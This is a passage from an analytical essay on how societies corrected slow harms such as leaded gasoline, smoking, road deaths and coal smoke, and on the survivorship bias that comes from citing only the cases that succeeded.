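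Olson's theory also makes it hard to see how reformers ever beat a concentrated industry. The political scientist James Q. Wilson had a partial answer. In a 1980 book, which DeLong (1982) reviewed in *Models of Regulation*, Wilson distinguished four kinds of politics by who pays for a policy and who benefits from it. The examples here are mostly from the five cases:

| | A few benefit | Many benefit |
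|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest-group politics (workers' compensation) | Entrepreneurial politics (limits on lead in gasoline) |
| **Many pay** | Client politics (harbour works) | Majoritarian politics (British smoke control) |

Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* includes harbour works, which benefit one port at the expense of all taxpayers. In entrepreneurial politics, by contrast, the beneficiaries are too scattered to organise, so reform depends on someone acting for them. Patterson and Needleman did this over lead, as did a campaign group that petitioned the federal government in 1970 to curb lead in exhaust, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Getting lead out of gasoline*. In his book, Wilson also stresses the professional training of officials. William Haddon's public-health approach to car crashes is a good example.

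As Gustavsson (1980) explains in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, Wilson classifies a policy change by how it would shift costs and benefits. The same harm can therefore produce different politics at different times. For example, opponents of lead limits became divided once many refiners had paid to comply.

DeLong passes on an objection from another reviewer, who asked what happens when nobody knows where the costs and benefits will fall. This was partly the case with the American acid rain program, whose health benefits were unexpectedly large.

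### Named victims and sudden disasters

A sympathetic victim might make up for weak organisation. In 1987 Jessica McClure, an eighteen-month-old American girl, was trapped in a well for 58 hours, and the public gave her family more than $700,000. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) uses her case to illustrate the tendency to spend more on saving known people than on saving the same number of unknown ones.

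They asked people to rate how important it was to prevent deaths in various scenarios, and tested four possible causes of the effect:

1. People know vivid details about the victim.
2. The victim will certainly die without help.
3. The deaths make up a large share of some group.
4. The decision comes after the accident instead of before it.

The share of a group that was harmed mattered most. If 120 people die in a plane crash, they are a tiny fraction of all air travellers but everyone on that plane. This may help explain why the Monongah mine explosion of 1907 caused a national outcry, while the scattered accidents that killed far more miners that year did not. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) found that people gave more to a victim who had already been chosen than to one yet to be chosen, even when they didn't know who the victim was.

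Later evidence suggests that the identifiable victim effect is small. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, pooled 41 studies and found a correlation of 0.05, which means that identifying the victim explained about 0.25% of the variation in how much people helped. In one of the best-known experiments, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006, *Sympathy and callousness*) reported that teaching people about this bias made them less generous to identified victims without making them more generous to unidentified ones. Maier and colleagues repeated the study in 2024 and found no identifiable victim effect, according to FORRT's replication record. These experiments mostly measure donations to charity, so they are weak evidence either way about what persuades legislators to act.

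The theory of how disasters contribute to reform is better developed, and comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises it as three things that develop separately: public awareness of a problem, experts' proposals, and the political climate. A proposal has a real chance only when all three come together in a brief *policy window*, which a crisis can open. Because proposals take years to prepare, it helps to have one ready before the window opens. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) say many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone can use them.

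The London smog fits this account well, because Charles Gandy had proposed smokeless zones sixteen years earlier. The deaths of lead workers in 1924 also drew attention to a danger, but federal officials had no power to control the product.

Kingdon's theory can explain too much, though, because a historian can say the window was open if a law follows a disaster and that something was missing if none does. Signé reports that critics have asked whether the theory makes testable predictions or only describes events. He also cites Thomas Birkland's more specific finding that a disaster's effect depends partly on how clear its causes are and whether organised groups are ready to use it. The evidence on corporate scandals is similar. Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue that scandals can rouse the public enough to overcome big business, but the Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate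 democracy* calls the record of policy change mixed, especially in the United States.

### The conditions tested on the five cases

The entries below are judgements, and several could reasonably be different. "Urban air" covers both British coal smoke and American acid rain.

| Condition | Roads | Workplaces | Leaded gasoline | Smoking | Urban air |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcome | Yes | Accidents yes, disease mostly no | Poorly before the late 1970s | Yes | Yes |
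| Identifiable victim | Yes | Accidents yes, disease rarely | Factory workers only | Partly | Rarely |
| Scattered opposition | Partly | Partly | No | No | Smoke yes, acid rain no |
| Control point | Cars yes, drivers no | Partly | Yes | Partly | Smoke no, acid rain yes |
| Affordable substitute | Yes | Often | Yes | Not for most of the period | Yes |
| Triggering event | No | Mainly in mining | Not for the phaseout | No | Smoke yes, acid rain no |
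| Independent corrector | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Smoking and leaded gasoline both declined despite opposition from concentrated industries, so scattered opposition was clearly not necessary. According to Cochran's *There They Go Again*, a campaigner's account of the lead dispute, the companies selling lead additives tried to reverse the phasedown in 1978, 1982 and 1985. During the 1973 oil crisis, one of them advertised that the phasedown would waste a million barrels of oil a day. Phillips Petroleum estimated that unleaded gasoline would require an extra 300,000 to 600,000 barrels of crude oil a day and $8 billion to $15 billion of investment in refineries.

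Having only a few firms makes an industry hard to defeat in a legislature but easier to regulate once it has lost. EPA's 1985 rule applied to refineries instead of filling stations or drivers, and it cut the limit on lead in leaded gasoline by 91% within a year. Four tobacco companies signed the 1998 settlement, and the price of cigarettes rose across the country. Control over the companies gave only partial control over smoking, because they could raise prices and stop advertising but could not make addicted customers quit.

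In Britain, by contrast, Parliament passed the Clean Air Act within four years of the smog, but most councils were slow to use it. Concentrated industries may therefore delay the first effective law, while scattered sources may delay results after a law passes. Britain eventually cleaned up millions of chimneys, so correction does not require a control point either.

### Why lead left gasoline but stayed in old paint

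All five harms declined, so they cannot show which conditions separate success from failure. Lead paint is a useful comparison to leaded gasoline because both involved the same poison in the same country over the same decades. The United States banned lead in residential paint in 1978, but much of the old paint is still on the walls.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has surveyed homes for lead four times, in 1990, 2000, 2006 and 2019 (Ashley, 2021, *Findings on Lead-Based Paint/Hazards from the American Healthy Homes Survey II*). An early national estimate put the number of homes with lead paint somewhere in the building at 64 million, give or take 7 million (reproduced in InspectAPedia's *Lead poisoning survey*). The 2000 survey found lead paint in 38 million homes, or 40% (EPA's *I thought lead-based paint had been phased out*), and the 2019 survey found it in 34.6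 million, or 29.4% (HUD's *Lead Hazards in U.S. Housing*).

Owners cannot have removed lead paint from 26 million homes in ten years, so most of the first drop must come from differences between the surveys. The number of homes with lead paint then fell by only 9% between 2000 and 2019. The percentage fell faster because the country had about 23 million more homes by 2019, and new homes have no lead paint.

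Some of the candidate conditions favoured correcting the harm from lead paint. Its victims were easier to identify than those of exhaust. Glavinskas and Galst describe how Philip Landrigan, a young doctor in Boston in the late 1960s, saw children who had swallowed chips of lead paint, and many of them died. Treating homes also worked. In an evaluation by HUD, lead dust on floors fell by 64% over three years and the blood lead of the children living there fell by 26%. The fall in blood lead may be partly because the children were older by then and put fewer things in their mouths, but that would not explain the cleaner floors.

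Joel Schwartz, first author of EPA's 1985 study of lead in gasoline, observes in *Societal Benefits of Reducing Lead Exposure* (1994) that governments tend to adopt cheap measures and avoid expensive ones, often regardless of how much each protects public health. He thinks policy on lead paint lagged behind because EPA had put a dollar value on the benefits of removing lead from gasoline, while HUD had not done the same for paint. Without an estimate of the benefits, the large cost of removing lead paint was easy to reject.

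This is plausible, since later studies found that reducing lead paint hazards was worth the cost. *Childhood lead poisoning* (Gould, 2009) estimated a return of $17 to $221 for each dollar spent on controlling paint hazards. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2017) estimated a much lower return of $3.10 per dollar for lead-safe renovation. Even the lower figure might have helped HUD argue for more money in the 1980s.

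The timing counts against Schwartz's explanation, because EPA issued its first health-based limits on lead in gasoline in 1973, twelve years before the study. Schwartz was also judging the importance of his own work. By 2000 both agencies were estimating the benefits of reducing children's exposure to lead, according to Lutter (2000), and EPA had used such estimates to propose standards for homes that would cost $58 billion. Those estimates did not produce a fall in lead paint comparable to the fall in gasoline lead. The number of homes with lead paint fell 9% in nineteen years, which is slow, although the number is a crude measure of progress because an owner can make a home safer by sealing the paint in.

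The lack of a control point explains more. A change in refinery rules altered gasoline nationwide, while old paint has to be dealt with one home at a time. The Economic Policy Institute (1994) put the cost of removing it completely at $5,500 to $40,000 per home. Even at the lowest price, clearing 64 million homes would have cost about $350 billion. By comparison, Schwartz and colleagues had estimated the cost of the 1985 gasoline rule at $608 million for 1986. The Economic Policy Institute also warned that careless renovation could increase the risk of poisoning, so each job needs some supervision.

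Who pays also matters. Refiners could spread their costs over millions of drivers, at little expense to the government. Lead paint work needs either public money or a large payment from an owner, who may not live in the building. In 1979, HUD was seeking more money for its paint program while President Carter considered halting the gasoline phasedown, according to Mother Jones. Funding is still insecure. A House spending bill for 2026 would take back $417 million of earlier grants, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Lead Hazard Control and Healthy Homes*.

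Bellinger and Bellinger say that childhood lead poisoning mostly affected families with little political or economic power, which encouraged people to blame the victims. But almost everyone breathed lead from exhaust, including the families of legislators.

The comparison has a weakness, however, because drivers burn gasoline soon after they buy it, while paint stays on a wall for decades. Exposure from gasoline therefore starts to fall as soon as refiners stop adding lead. The 1978 ban also acted on a control point, the paint manufacturers, and it dealt with new paint much as the refinery rules dealt with new gasoline. A fairer counterpart to old paint is the lead that exhaust left in roadside soil, which the refinery rules did not remove. A control point seems to help most with a harm that needs a continuing supply, and much less with damage that has already accumulated.

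### Which conditions look necessary

An independent corrector is the condition most likely to be necessary. All five corrections had one. In the case of lead, little changed while the industry controlled the research. Policy changed after Patterson challenged the industry's findings and Congress gave the new EPA power over fuel additives. Gradual disempowerment would also threaten the independence of correctors more directly than it would threaten any of the other conditions.

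It is harder to tell whether having a measurable outcome helped make correction possible. EPA limited lead in gasoline before there was a national survey of blood lead, and Congress cut sulphur dioxide without knowing its main effect on health. So reform can begin with poor measurements, although better ones help people see whether it works and justify going further. Because nobody would have listed these harms as corrected without figures showing a fall, every case on the list would have a measurable outcome even if measurement did nothing to bring about reform.

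An affordable substitute made reform much easier, and the lack of one is a large part of the problem with old paint. But smoking fell for decades without a good substitute, so having one probably helps but isn't strictly necessary. The same is true of a control point. Identifiable victims and triggering events can speed up reform, but the acid rain program had neither.

Five cases cannot settle which conditions made correction possible. Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways (2⁷), and five cases show at most five of those combinations. Many entries in the table are "partly", so another historian could reach a different ranking. The cases are also not independent, since four are mainly American and involved the same Congress and some of the same agencies.

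One condition may also make up for the weakness of another. British grants partly offset the difficulty of regulating millions of fireplaces, and a mine explosion could draw attention that scattered deaths did not. Wilson doubted that any single explanation would cover regulatory politics, and compared the search for one to looking for a single explanation of disease.

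## The deaths and damage that came before correction

A slow harm can count as corrected even if the correction came sixty years after the first warning. The argument from precedent therefore leaves out how much damage was done in the meantime and how much of it people could have prevented.

The cumulative toll covers all the damage. The avoidable part is the *cost of delay*, which compares each year's actual harm with the harm attainable using that year's knowledge and means:

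cost of delay = sum over all years of (actual harm − attainable harm)

For example, a driver who died in 1910 and could have been saved only by an airbag counts toward the cumulative toll but not toward the harm caused by delay.

### The same reform after ten years and after thirty

Suppose a harm kills 10,000 people a year, and a reform would immediately cut that to 4,000. Suppose also that the reform is already possible when scientists give a credible warning. Each year of delay after the warning then results in 6,000 deaths that the reform would have prevented.

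| When the reform starts | Deaths over 50 years | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 200,000 | 0 |
| After 10 years | 260,000 | 60,000 |
| After 30 years | 380,000 | 180,000 |

Yearly deaths end up 60% lower in all three cases, so comparing only the first and last years would not show the extra 120,000 deaths from waiting thirty years instead of ten. If the harm also grows by 3% a year, as it might when people drive more, the deaths from delay rise to about 69,000 for a ten-year wait and 285,000 for a thirty-year wait.

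The number of deaths attributed to delay depends heavily on the year from which the delay is counted. Suppose the warning comes at the same time, but nobody invents the necessary device until year 20. A reform in year 30 is then only ten years late, and 60,000 deaths are attributed to delay instead of 180,000, although the same number of people die.

The delay in correcting the harm from leaded gasoline could be measured from at least three plausible starting years. If we start with Yandell Henderson's speech in 1925, most of the damage counts as a result of delay, because refiners already had other ways to raise octane. Starting with Clair Patterson's 1965 paper leaves out four decades of exposure. The review *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* says there was no convincing evidence that fairly low levels of lead reduced IQ until 1979. By that standard, EPA acted early,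 because it had issued its first limits six years before.

The 1979 date is too generous, because convincing evidence might have come sooner if the Public Health Service had not left the research to the industry in 1926. The definition of the cost of delay has the same weakness, because it measures each year's harm against what people knew at the time and so excuses a government that avoided finding out. But hindsight can also make a delay look worse than it was. Officials in 1925 heard many warnings, and the correct ones are easier to pick out a century later.

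### Lags and tolls for the five harms

The table gives a rate or level of exposure for each harm: deaths per mile, deaths per worker, lead in the average child's blood, the share of adults who smoke, and smoke in the air. The first four rows are for the United States, and the last is for Britain.

| Harm | First credible warning | First effective national measure | Harm had halved | Correction lag | Cumulative toll |
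|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road deaths | 1923, first death rate per mile | 1966, safety acts | 1946 | 23 years | About 4 million deaths, 1899–2023 |
| Workplace deaths | 1907, Allegheny County survey | 1911–21, compensation laws in 43 states | By 1970 | At most 63 years | Very roughly 1.5 million accidental deaths since 1913 |
| Leaded gasoline | 1925, Henderson's speech | 1973, EPA rules | Mid-1980s | About 60 years | Up to 824 million IQ points among people alive in 2015 |
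| Smoking | 1950, hospital studies | 1964, Surgeon General's report | About 2005 | 55 years | 20.8 million early deaths, 1965–2014 |
| Coal smoke | 1840s, anti-smoke societies | 1956, Clean Air Act | By 1973 | About 130 years | No overall estimate |

Several of these dates are judgements. The lag for coal smoke is only about 20 years if counted from the 1952 smog, but it could be counted from much earlier, since Dialogue Earth describes hundreds of years of pollution in London and repeated, mostly ineffective attempts to reduce it. The date for lead is approximate because no national survey measured children's blood between 1980 and 1988.

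Road deaths have the shortest lag, but the death rate had already halved twenty years before the first effective national law, and it took about sixteen years after that law to halve again. The number of people killed each year has never halved. Its lowest point since the 1972 peak was 32,479 in 2011, about 40% below that peak.

For lead and coal smoke, most of the lag came before the first effective national measure. The first such measure for lead took 48 years, and children's blood lead halved only about 12 years later. For smoking, most of the lag came after the Surgeon General's report, with 14 years before it and about 41 after, partly because many smokers could not easily quit.

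Most of the four million road deaths came after the main reform. In the federal series, about 1.5 million people had died by the end of 1966, when the safety acts were new, and about 2.5 million more died from 1967 through 2024.

The smoking figure, from the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), includes nearly 2.5 million non-smokers killed by second-hand smoke, 108,000 deaths from conditions related to pregnancy and birth, and 86,000 deaths in house fires. Without these, the total is about 18.2 million, close to the 17.7 million that Holford and colleagues estimated for a slightly shorter period.

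Nobody has a reliable national total for deaths at work. The 1.5 million is a rough estimate, made by drawing straight lines between about 23,000 deaths in 1913, 14,000 in 1970, 6,217 in 1992 and 5,070 in 2024. It leaves out nearly all occupational disease, which may well have killed more people than accidents did.

Hanlon (2024), in *London Fog*, studied weekly deaths in London from 1866 to 1965 and concluded that pollution during fogs caused at least one in every 200. In a city with 60,000 deaths a year, that would be 300 a year, or 30,000 over the century, far more than the roughly 4,000 who died in the 1952 smog. In ProMarket, he compares the effect to that of suicide or smallpox. The estimate covers only part of the damage from coal smoke, because it excludes the harm from years of breathing ordinary smoky air.

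Hanlon also found that measles and tuberculosis made polluted air deadlier. As these diseases became rarer, fogs killed fewer people even when the air was just as dirty. Some of the fall in deaths was therefore due to better control of infectious disease rather than to smoke control.

### The estimate of 824 million lost IQ points

Lead did much of its damage without killing anyone, so a count of deaths would miss most of it. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that childhood lead exposure had cost Americans alive in 2015 a total of 824,097,690 IQ points, an average of 2.6 each. They reached this number in four steps:

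1. They took blood-lead measurements for 11,616 young children from national surveys between 1976 and 2016, and sorted them into seven bands.
2. There were no such surveys before 1976, so they estimated children's blood lead back to 1940 from how much leaded gasoline the country used. They based this on how the two had moved together between 1976 and 1993.
3. They applied the results to the number of people from each birth year who were still alive in 2015. More than 170 million of them had probably had over 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) as young children.
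4. They assigned an average IQ loss to each band, using an earlier analysis that pooled seven studies of children. They then multiplied each loss by the number of people in the band and added up the results.

The 20.8 million people born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, at 5.9 points each, or about 123 million points. Those born in the next five years lost 5.7 points each. These two groups account for 29% of all points lost, and everyone in them was born after Patterson's 1965 paper.

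The IQ total is stated to nine digits but is known much less precisely, and a lawyer writing for JD Supra complained of "false precision". McFarland and colleagues give a margin of error of about 3 million for the 170 million people exposed, but none for the IQ total. The lead levels for everyone born before 1976, including the worst-affected groups, are predictions. They could be wrong if, for example, lead that had built up in city soil made up a larger share of children's exposure in the 1980s than in the 1950s.

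The link between lead and IQ is also disputed. Claire Ernhart, who had contributed data to the pooled analysis, criticised it in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (2006). The analysis used blood lead measured at about the time of the IQ test because that measure had the strongest association with IQ. Ernhart argued that this association might be strong partly because the analysis had not fully adjusted for other influences on children, such as their parents' intelligence and their home environment.

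Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that the group, which then included Ernhart, had agreed in advance to use whichever measure best predicted IQ. They also cited studies in which recent or lifetime exposure predicted IQ better than early exposure. The advance agreement makes it less likely that they chose the measure to get a particular result, but it does not rule out the influences that worried Ernhart. If those influences explain part of the association, the true loss is smaller than 824 million.

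The estimate also covers lead from every source. *Childhood Lead-Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At-Risk Housing Nationwide* attributes all 824 million points to leaded gasoline, as other summaries often do. McFarland and colleagues call gasoline the dominant source, but the blood tests also picked up lead from paint, pipes and food. Gasoline supplied about half of the lead in the average American's blood in the 1970s, but removing half of a child's lead would prevent less than half of the IQ loss, because the first few micrograms do the most damage.

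The figure is too low in another respect, because it leaves out everyone who had died by 2015 and everyone born before 1940. McFarland and colleagues expect the total to fall to 709 million by 2030 because many of the people exposed will have died, rather than recovered. The loss was probably in the hundreds of millions of points, though the first digit is uncertain.

### Damage that outlasts the exposure

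Some harm stops as soon as the exposure does. A driver who gets home safely on a dangerous road suffers no later harm from the trip, and a new guardrail protects people as soon as it is in place. Delaying such a fix by ten years leads to roughly ten years of avoidable deaths.

Smoking and lead do damage that remains after exposure ends, though smokers who quit early enough can undo much of the added risk. According to Public Citizen's *Surgeon General's Report Chronicles 50 Years of Efforts to End Smoking*, quitting by 40 cuts the risk of an early death from smoking by about 90%, but quitting by 60 cuts it by only about 40%. A reform that persuades someone to quit at 60 instead of 40 therefore prevents much less of the harm.

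The effects of childhood lead exposure mostly persist and sometimes get worse, according to McFarland and colleagues. A conference abstract cited in *Childhood Lead-Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At-Risk Housing Nationwide* links lead in the air between 1960 and 1974 to memory problems half a century later. If this early evidence is right, people are still developing symptoms from leaded fuel that refiners stopped making decades ago. Exposure has not fully ended either. EPA says young American children now get most of their lead from contaminated house dust.

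Other losses cannot be undone. Reform cannot bring back people who died in crashes or give adults who grew up exposed to lead a childhood without it. As medicine improves, a few harms that are now permanent may become treatable. *Animal Models of Childhood Exposure to Lead or Manganese*, for example, assesses possible treatments for the lasting effects of lead on attention and self-control.

### Harm that moved to other countries

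National figures also leave out harm that moved abroad, which can make a correction look more complete than it was. In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air. Most of the affected plants recycled car batteries, and the air near them soon contained much less lead. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen's *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* found that American exports of used batteries to Mexico then rose sharply, and that Mexican recycling plants increased production.

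NBER's *Tighter US Lead Pollution Standards Shifted Industry to Mexico* summarizes a study that compared births within two miles of the Mexican plants with births slightly farther away, because families in both areas would have had much the same hospitals and local economy. Birth outcomes got worse close to the plants, where more babies had low birth weight. An American agency that counted only American children would have missed this harm when it evaluated the rule.

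Leaded gasoline stayed in use up to 25 years longer in poorer countries than in the United States, mostly because their governments phased it out later rather than because American rules moved it there. A UNICEF report cited by McFarland and colleagues estimates that 800 million children worldwide still have high lead exposure, largely because developing countries do too little to regulate industries such as battery recycling.

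Smoking declined in the United States while the number of smokers worldwide grew with the population. Falling sales at home gave American cigarette companies more reason to look for customers abroad, but American tobacco control did not cause the worldwide growth.

Reform can also spread to other countries. The environmental group NRDC, which sued EPA over lead in 1972, helped form an international partnership in 2002 to finish phasing out leaded gasoline, starting in sub-Saharan Africa. According to NRDC's *Getting the Lead Out of Gasoline Around the Globe*, its campaign eventually reached more than 175 countries. Governments that acted later could use fuels and engines that had already worked elsewhere, so they did not have to repeat the American dispute from the beginning.

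### Two readings of the same record

The hopeful reading of these cases is that societies correct themselves. All five harms fell substantially despite ignorance, addiction and well-funded opposition. Holford and colleagues estimate that tobacco control alone prevented about 8 million premature deaths in the United States. NRDC concludes from the lead phaseout that no environmental problem is too big to solve.

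On the darker reading, societies correct themselves only after enormous losses. Millions of people died on the roads or from smoking after the danger was clear, and a generation of American children grew up with lead in their blood. A report from the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services calls the smoking epidemic one of the century's greatest public health catastrophes and its decline one of public health's greatest successes. In the same report, assistant health secretary Howard Koh warned against assuming that past success guarantees future progress.

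Both readings are correct, but the second matters more for a harm that could become irreversible for a whole society. None of these five did, and whether people could recover influence lost to AI is disputed. If a harm became irreversible thirty years after the first credible warning, road deaths per mile would have halved in time, but children's blood lead and the smoking rate would not have. Coal smoke would have halved in time only if the thirty years were counted from the 1952 smog.

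## Survivorship bias: the slow harms missing from the list

People cite road deaths, workplace deaths, leaded gasoline, smoking and coal smoke because all five declined. A list made this way can show that correction is possible, but not how often it happens. *Survivorship bias* is the error of judging only from the cases that passed a selection. This is the objection to the claim that societies corrected many slow harms, which is premise 1 of the argument from precedent.

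### Selecting on the outcome

Political scientists call a closely related mistake *selection on the dependent variable*, which means choosing cases by the outcome being explained. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) is the standard statement of the problem. Its main example is the theory that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Many scholars reached that conclusion after studying five fast-growing countries (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico) and noticing that all five governments tightly controlled workers and unions.

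Geddes tested this on a much larger group of developing countries. She scored labour repression in each country from 1 (unions were free, and strikes were legal and fairly common) to 4 (the government banned or fully controlled unions, or violence against workers was severe), and compared the scores with growth per person between 1960 and 1982. Across the whole group, repression explained only 7% of the variation in growth, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. The slow-growing countries, which nobody had looked at, repressed labour just as often as the fast-growing ones.

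We could make the same mistake with premise 3. If all five corrected harms had good measurements, we learn little from that unless uncorrected harms lacked them.

Geddes also found that a set of cases can be biased even when nobody picks them by outcome. Among East Asian countries, repression seemed to explain 56% of the variation in growth. But East Asia grew by an average of 5.2% a year over the period, compared with 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region meant choosing fast-growing countries. Choosing well-documented harms in rich democracies may have a similar effect, because governments that keep good records may also be better at reform. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article on selection bias in case studies, argues that researchers should worry about this bias even if they don't care whether their findings apply beyond the cases they chose.

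### How selective citation inflates the success rate

Suppose there are 100 slow harms, and that writers cite 90% of the corrected ones but only 30% of the rest. The table shows what a reader would see at true correction rates of 50% and 20%.

| | True rate 50% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected harms | 50 | 20 |
| Corrected harms cited | 45 | 18 |
| Uncorrected harms | 50 | 80 |
| Uncorrected harms cited | 15 | 24 |
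| Successes among cited cases | 45 of 60, or 75% | 18 of 42, or 43% |

In both columns, selective citation multiplies the odds of success by three, because writers are three times as likely to cite a success as a failure:

odds of success among cited cases = true odds × (share of successes cited ÷ share of failures cited)

A reader who knew both citation rates could work backwards to the true success rate, but nobody knows them for slow harms, and the 90% and 30% here are invented. If writers never cite failures, every cited case is a success whether the true rate is 50%, 20% or 2%. The five harms above were selected this way, so they provide no estimate of the true rate.

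### Harms that are still uncorrected

Greenhouse gases are the most obvious omission. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the planet. The air contained about 315 parts per million of carbon dioxide when regular measurements began on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, and about 425 by 2024. Emissions have fallen in Britain and some other rich countries, but the worldwide concentration is still rising.

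This case is awkward for premise 3. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide very accurately, and many courts, agencies and research bodies are free to act against it, but those conditions have not been enough. The opposition includes rich companies and billions of people who use fossil fuels, and no single government can control total emissions.

Antibiotic resistance is harder to classify because societies have reduced some of the damage without stopping its spread. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless use would breed resistant bacteria. The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project estimates that resistance directly caused 1.06 million deaths in 1990 and 1.14 million in 2021. Since the world's population grew by about half over that period, the death rate fell by more than a quarter. But most of the improvement was among young children, probably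 because vaccines and cleaner water prevented many infections. Deaths among people over 70 rose by more than 80%.

PFAS, a large family of chemicals used in products such as non-stick pans and firefighting foam, are a harm that has been only partly corrected. They break down so slowly that they build up in water and in people. The main American manufacturer of one of them, PFOS, began phasing it out in 2000, and CDC surveys show that its average level in Americans' blood had fallen by more than 85% by 2017–18. But manufacturers replaced PFOS partly with other PFAS, and the older chemicals remain in soil and groundwater, so looking only at the decline in PFOS makes the correction seem more complete than it is.

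The loss of wild species also belongs on the list. So do old lead paint and most occupational disease, two failures related to the successes already described.

Some of these harms may yet be corrected. In 1960, smoking and leaded gasoline would both have looked like failures of reform. The lack of correction so far therefore does not prove that these harms will never be corrected, but it would be equally wrong to leave them out because they might be.

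### The Newfoundland cod

The cod off northern Newfoundland and Labrador supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). The stock shrank through the 1970s, recovered in the 1980s and collapsed in the early 1990s. The government stopped most commercial fishing in 1992, after the collapse had begun.

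Part of the problem was measurement. Commercial catch rates can stay high while a stock shrinks, because boats go wherever fish remain. Scientists who rely on those rates can badly overestimate how many fish are left. The sea was also exceptionally cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. Some of the loss might have happened even under better management. But *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?* (Owens, 2021) describes research that concluded the fishery could have survived if earlier decisions had been less short-sighted. The closure put 30,000 people out of work.

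For about thirty years this was a standard example of a harm that people recognised too late, but it now looks less permanent. The commercial fishery reopened in 2024, and in 2026 Fisheries and Oceans Canada classed the stock as healthy for the first time since the closure. The department estimates the spawning stock (fish old enough to breed) at 542,000 tonnes, up from 284,000 in 2022.

Part of the improvement in status comes from a change in the definition. Canada calls a stock critical if it falls below a limit based on the number of spawning fish that would support the largest sustainable catch. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) reports that a 2023 review changed the model and the limit, which put the 2021 stock at 1.16 times the limit. Oceans North's *New Science for Depleted Northern Cod Stock Highlights Importance of Evidence-based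 Management* (2023) pointed out that the stock was now probably out of the critical zone, although estimates of its size had hardly changed. The limit has since come down further. If a stock stays at 300,000 tonnes while its limit drops from 300,000 to 240,000, it goes from the edge of the critical zone to 25% above the limit. The 2026 assessment warns that the stock's status has tended to improve more than its size.

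The government has nevertheless raised the quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) says that this puts the recovery at risk and that total removals, including other fishing, will exceed 65,000 tonnes. At about that level of removals, the government projects a 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026.

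Neighbouring stocks are doing worse. Cod in the northern Gulf of St Lawrence are still in the critical zone, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026), and so are those off Newfoundland's south coast, according to Ardis's *South Coast Cod Stock Deep in Critical Zone* (2026). Citing only northern cod as a recovery would repeat the selection error on a small scale.

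### The "Late lessons" reports

The closest thing to a systematic list of slow harms is a pair of reports from the European Environment Agency. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covers 14 hazards, including asbestos, radiation and the overfishing of stocks such as Newfoundland cod. The earliest warning it identifies is from 1896, when people first reported injuries from radiation. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that experts on each hazard answered the same questions, starting with when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators did about it. This makes the cases easier to compare than separate histories written for different purposes.

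The European Environment Agency did not choose the hazards at random, however. For the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the editors selected topics with advice from an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. They approached authors who had already studied each case extensively, often as participants. Most of the cases in both volumes are what the agency calls *false negatives*, hazards that had early warnings but no preventive action.

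These reports also select on the outcome, but in the opposite direction. If a list includes 90% of the failures and only 30% of the successes, a true correction rate of 50% looks like 25%. The reports are good evidence that long delays are common enough to fill two large volumes, but not of what share of all warnings people ignored.

### Harms that people prevented early

People rarely write histories of dangers that were dealt with promptly. Maynard, in a review of *Late lessons from early warnings*, gives the example of drugs that companies abandon after worrying laboratory results. Some of those drugs would have injured people and others would have been harmless, but nobody will find out which. He concludes that *Late lessons* clearly takes the view that regulators often get things wrong, but that there is no way of knowing how often they get things right.

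Counting these missing successes could raise the success rate considerably. Suppose societies corrected 20 of 100 slow harms and stopped another 20 before they did noticeable damage. They would then have dealt successfully with 40 of 120 dangers, or a third instead of a fifth.

The damage to the ozone layer falls between prevention and late correction. In 1974, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs 13 years later, in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a far quicker response than those to smoking or lead. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2009 that the protocol had prevented about 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

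The European Environment Agency nevertheless includes CFCs among its late lessons, because children growing up in 2001 would still get thousands of extra skin cancers. Scientists do not expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover fully until about the 2060s. The response was fast, but the time from warning to a large fall in the damage, which is the measure used for the other five harms, will be several decades.

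### False alarms

Some warnings are wrong, and ignoring those is not a failure. For the first "Late lessons" volume, the editors looked for cases where regulators had acted against a danger that turned out not to exist. They invited industry representatives to suggest some, but found none they considered strong enough to include. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions two candidates for later study: the dumping of sewage sludge in the North Sea, and the Millennium Bug, a software fault that people feared would disable computers in 2000.

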